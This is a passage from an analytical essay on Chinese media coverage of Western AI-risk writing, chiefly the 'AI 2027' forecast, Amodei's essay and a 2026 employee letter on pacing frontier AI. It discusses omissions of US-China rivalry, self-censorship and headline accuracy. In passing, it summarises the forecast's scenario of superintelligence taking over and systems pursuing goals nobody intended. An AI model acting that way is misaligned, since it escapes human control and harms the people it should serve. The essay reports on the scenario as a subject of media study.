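Most of the sources avoided such material. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. It came up in 60% of the sources on "AI 2027" but 18% of those on Amodei's essay. Each essay had just over 20 sources, so 18% is about four posts, and one more would have raised the figure by nearly five percentage points. The exact percentages are therefore imprecise, though the gap between the two essays is large enough to take seriously.

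### Xinzhiyuan's post on "AI 2027"

The other study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* by jeanne_ and eeeee, is much smaller. It examined nine items: one news article, a discussion on Zhihu, two videos and five blog posts. Xinzhiyuan published the news article on WeChat on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the AI 2027 forecast came out, and it then appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper.

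Its headline begins "The doomsday timeline is here!" (末日时间表来了) and describes a 76-page simulation in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027 and humans become NPCs, the background characters in video games. "Doomsday" and "NPCs" are dramatic wording, and the page count is slightly wrong, since the report has 71 pages. The takeover is harder to classify. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, and the headline omits the one in which people keep some control, but the Chinese word for "simulation" (推演) does identify the story as a scenario.

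The article is more balanced than its headline. It ends with experts who considered the forecast unscientific or unrealistic, quoting Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose. It also describes some of the forecasters' views as quite extreme, citing Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity.

Xinzhiyuan's timeline has eight entries, from late 2025 to December 2027, and none of them mentions China. In the original, rivalry leads both countries to cut corners on safety, even after signs that their systems are pursuing goals nobody intended. A reader of the Chinese timeline learns that machines are about to take control but not why nobody slowed down. By the omission test, this is a more serious fault than anything in the headline.

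The two studies seem to disagree about how many people read this material. jeanne_ and eeeee found low engagement across the board, with some items at 24, 105 and 844 views. Duff estimated that coverage of "AI 2027" had probably reached more than a million readers. Much of the difference is due to timing. The earlier study concentrated on 4 to 7 April 2025, while Duff counted a year later, when there were more posts and people had had more time to read each one.

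The earlier authors also had no readership figures for Xinzhiyuan's article or its two copies, which were probably among the most widely read items in their sample. Their own Zhihu discussion had 155,480 views, which is not low. Duff's total is an estimate too, because six of the sources had exceeded the limit of WeChat's public counter.

### Why China disappeared

The three main explanations for these omissions are that writers censored themselves, that officials told them what to leave out, or that writers thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Both studies favour self-censorship, though Duff thinks readers' interests probably played a part too.

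Readers' interests could explain why a summary says a lot about coding agents and has one line about chip controls, but they can't easily explain some of the other edits Duff found. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", which saves no space and seems unlikely to help readers who find politics dull. Political caution is by far the most likely reason for both changes.

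Xinzhiyuan's timeline is a less clear case, because reducing a long report to eight lines means cutting most of it. But a blogger on Tencent News published a timeline of similar length that kept an entry for China "fully awakening" in mid-2026, joking that it had already woken up. So a short timeline had room for China, and at least one writer on a large mainland platform thought it safe to mention. That blogger still removed the rivalry with the United States, which suggests that the rivalry was the sensitive part.

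Neither study contains direct evidence of an official instruction. People in China could open the "AI 2027" website without special software, all four of Duff's essays seemed to be freely accessible, and some sources discussed China openly. A general order to avoid the subject would have left less of this material available. A narrower instruction to large news outlets remains possible. jeanne_ and eeeee leave open whether the author, an editor, a publisher or the authorities made the cuts in Xinzhiyuan's post. Sina Finance and The Paper carried the same article, so its three appearances may reflect a single decision.

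Copying may also explain some omissions. Several Chinese items repeated the mistake about 76 pages, which suggests that their writers copied from one another or from a common source. A blogger who copied a timeline that already omitted China may not have decided to remove anything. If so, the share of sources that omit China overstates how many people chose to censor themselves.

### Alarm and accuracy

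Complaints about frightening AI articles on WeChat go back to at least 2015. William Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in his column *奇点理论* to an essay on superintelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban. A Chinese translation had spread on WeChat that February under a title describing it as "the strongest argument" (最强论证) on the subject.

Wang complained that the essay contained hand-drawn charts with no sources or real data, and alarming terms such as "time travel" and "superhuman AI". It drew on the theory that machines would soon overtake human intelligence and transform society. He called this junk science because nobody had given it a testable measure or supported it with repeatable experiments. He spent much of the column attacking the theory's best-known promoter, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, for exploiting people's fears and selling them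 longevity pills. Wang said people had "absolutely no need to worry" (完全没必要担心) about their safety.

His complaint about the charts was fair, and it would apply equally to a Chinese outlet that published such charts today. Kurzweil's business interests are a reason to check his claims, but they do not refute them. Wang's reassurance rested mainly on the weaknesses of software at the time, including poor Chinese-to-English translation and speech recognition that failed on strong accents. Those weaknesses could show that superintelligence was not close in 2015, but not that it would never be dangerous.

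Most of these objections were to Urban's argument, so even a perfect translation would have passed its faults on to Chinese readers. Duff's example of the Amodei summary is a good reply to anyone who treats alarm itself as the problem, because a writer can add a sword of Damocles to an essay and still report its argument correctly. But reporting a weak argument accurately doesn't make it stronger, so an outlet that mostly repackages foreign material also needs critics, and Xinzhiyuan's "AI 2027" post at least had some.

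### A joint letter in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies released a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, though the statement is easy to confuse with a call for a pause. The opening sentence of Fortune (2026) correctly describes tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

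Several of Xinzhiyuan's competitors covered the statement within a day. Their reports show what was normal among Chinese outlets, but not how Xinzhiyuan handled the statement.

*OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手* (闻, 2026), a QbitAI article republished by Sina, has a headline saying it is time for AI to hit the brakes (该踩刹车了). Its opening says the signatories want the American government to slow AI development, and to brake if necessary. Both present a request for the ability to slow AI development as a request to slow it. Later in the article, 闻 explains that the signatories do not want a complete halt and are asking for the option of a coordinated slowdown if the risks become critical. One of the 2023 posts about the pause letter followed the same pattern.

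Two other WeChat posts, both republished by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), have headlines that wrongly attribute 1,100 or more signatures to employees of OpenAI and Anthropic alone: *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) and *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告* (2026). The second also describes the statement as a warning to all humanity, although its request was to one government. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, and more than a fifth elsewhere. Adding 等 ("and others") after the company names would have corrected the first headline.

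Huxiu's summary of the post about brakes correctly explains that the signatories wanted a mechanism, not an immediate pause. It also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the idea the same day, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed. It adds that some critics suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour. But it describes the 2023 pause letter as led by Musk (马斯克牵头), who was only one of its signatories.

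The shortest and most accurate report was 吕 (2026), *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*, a two-sentence item for the financial outlet Yicai (第一财经). Its headline also uses the image of a brake, but for a mechanism the signatories want to build. Like the statement, 吕 reports that both companies and countries are under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. 闻 describes the problem at greater length, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side keeps racing because it can't trust the others to stop, but mentions only companies. This is a milder form of the omission Duff found. 闻 had room to mention countries, and may have left them out from caution or just to write about the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic.

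### Holding companies to account

Chinese journalists have been much more confrontational about AI companies at home. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes a study of 23 of the most influential investigative reports on AI published on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. Most were sceptical or hostile. The researchers found three main criticisms: machines were taking over human matters such as dating, apps were turning people's lives into data for systems that even engineers barely understood, and algorithms were depriving people of control, especially at work.

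The best-known report on AI risks, in People Magazine, described delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. After it spread widely, two large companies promised to change their apps and improve working conditions. Media pressure also helped limit the use of facial recognition at hotel check-ins. The risks covered did not include human extinction.

These cases show that WeChat articles can affect what companies do, but the researchers chose influential reports, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They add that it is hard to check whether companies keep their promises, and that an investigation is more likely to bring change when it fits what regulators already want. Chinese reporters also seldom follow regulation closely before an official decision. Xinzhiyuan could hardly have put the same pressure on OpenAI or Google with a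 translated news story, so it would be unfair to judge its 2023 coverage by whether those companies changed anything.

*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) covered a wider range of opinion, analysing 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts on AI ethics, all from before 2021. About a tenth of the concerns on each platform were for humanity, but this category includes fears that AI would weaken human relationships as well as fears that it would threaten the species. On WeChat, responsibility, privacy and bias each came up more often than concern for humanity.

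The sample came from a commercial search engine, whose ranking may have affected which articles were included, and it excluded purely factual news reports. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a news outlet like Xinzhiyuan covered existential risk, but they do show that Chinese readers could find arguments about AI's dangers on WeChat well before the pause letter.

### Do officials and developers take notice?

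Duff suggests that contributors to Xinzhiyuan and Synced may have significant influence over Chinese policymakers and important employees at AI companies. Duff draws the proposed route from Matt Sheehan's research on Chinese regulation, which describes how academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates and pass ideas on to the people drafting rules. This is plausible, but officials or developers would have to read the posts, learn something new from them, and act differently as a result.

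Duff's readership figures don't show who the readers were. The only state-affiliated interest Duff found came from The Paper, which picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank, which discussed another. Many of the people most likely to advise the government don't need a news outlet to learn about Western arguments. Researchers wrote 47% of the WeChat articles that Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied, and most articles on the platform cited American or European sources. In April 2026, two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, appeared on a panel about existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders.

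The evidence that online criticism can influence policy is better for domestic problems. In 2018 the Chinese company Megvii provoked widespread anger with a video of a system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions. Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that the Ministry of Education then issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. But that case involved a visible harm and a company that was clearly responsible, which gave officials much more to act on than a translated forecast about superintelligence would.

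Official language is also a poor way to detect influence. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, and it covers everything from loss of control to cyberattacks and politically sensitive content (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A new policy on AI *anquan* published after a wave of doomsday headlines might be unrelated to them. Interviews with the officials who drafted it would be better evidence, as would a document that repeated one of Xinzhiyuan's own mistakes, such as the 76 pages.
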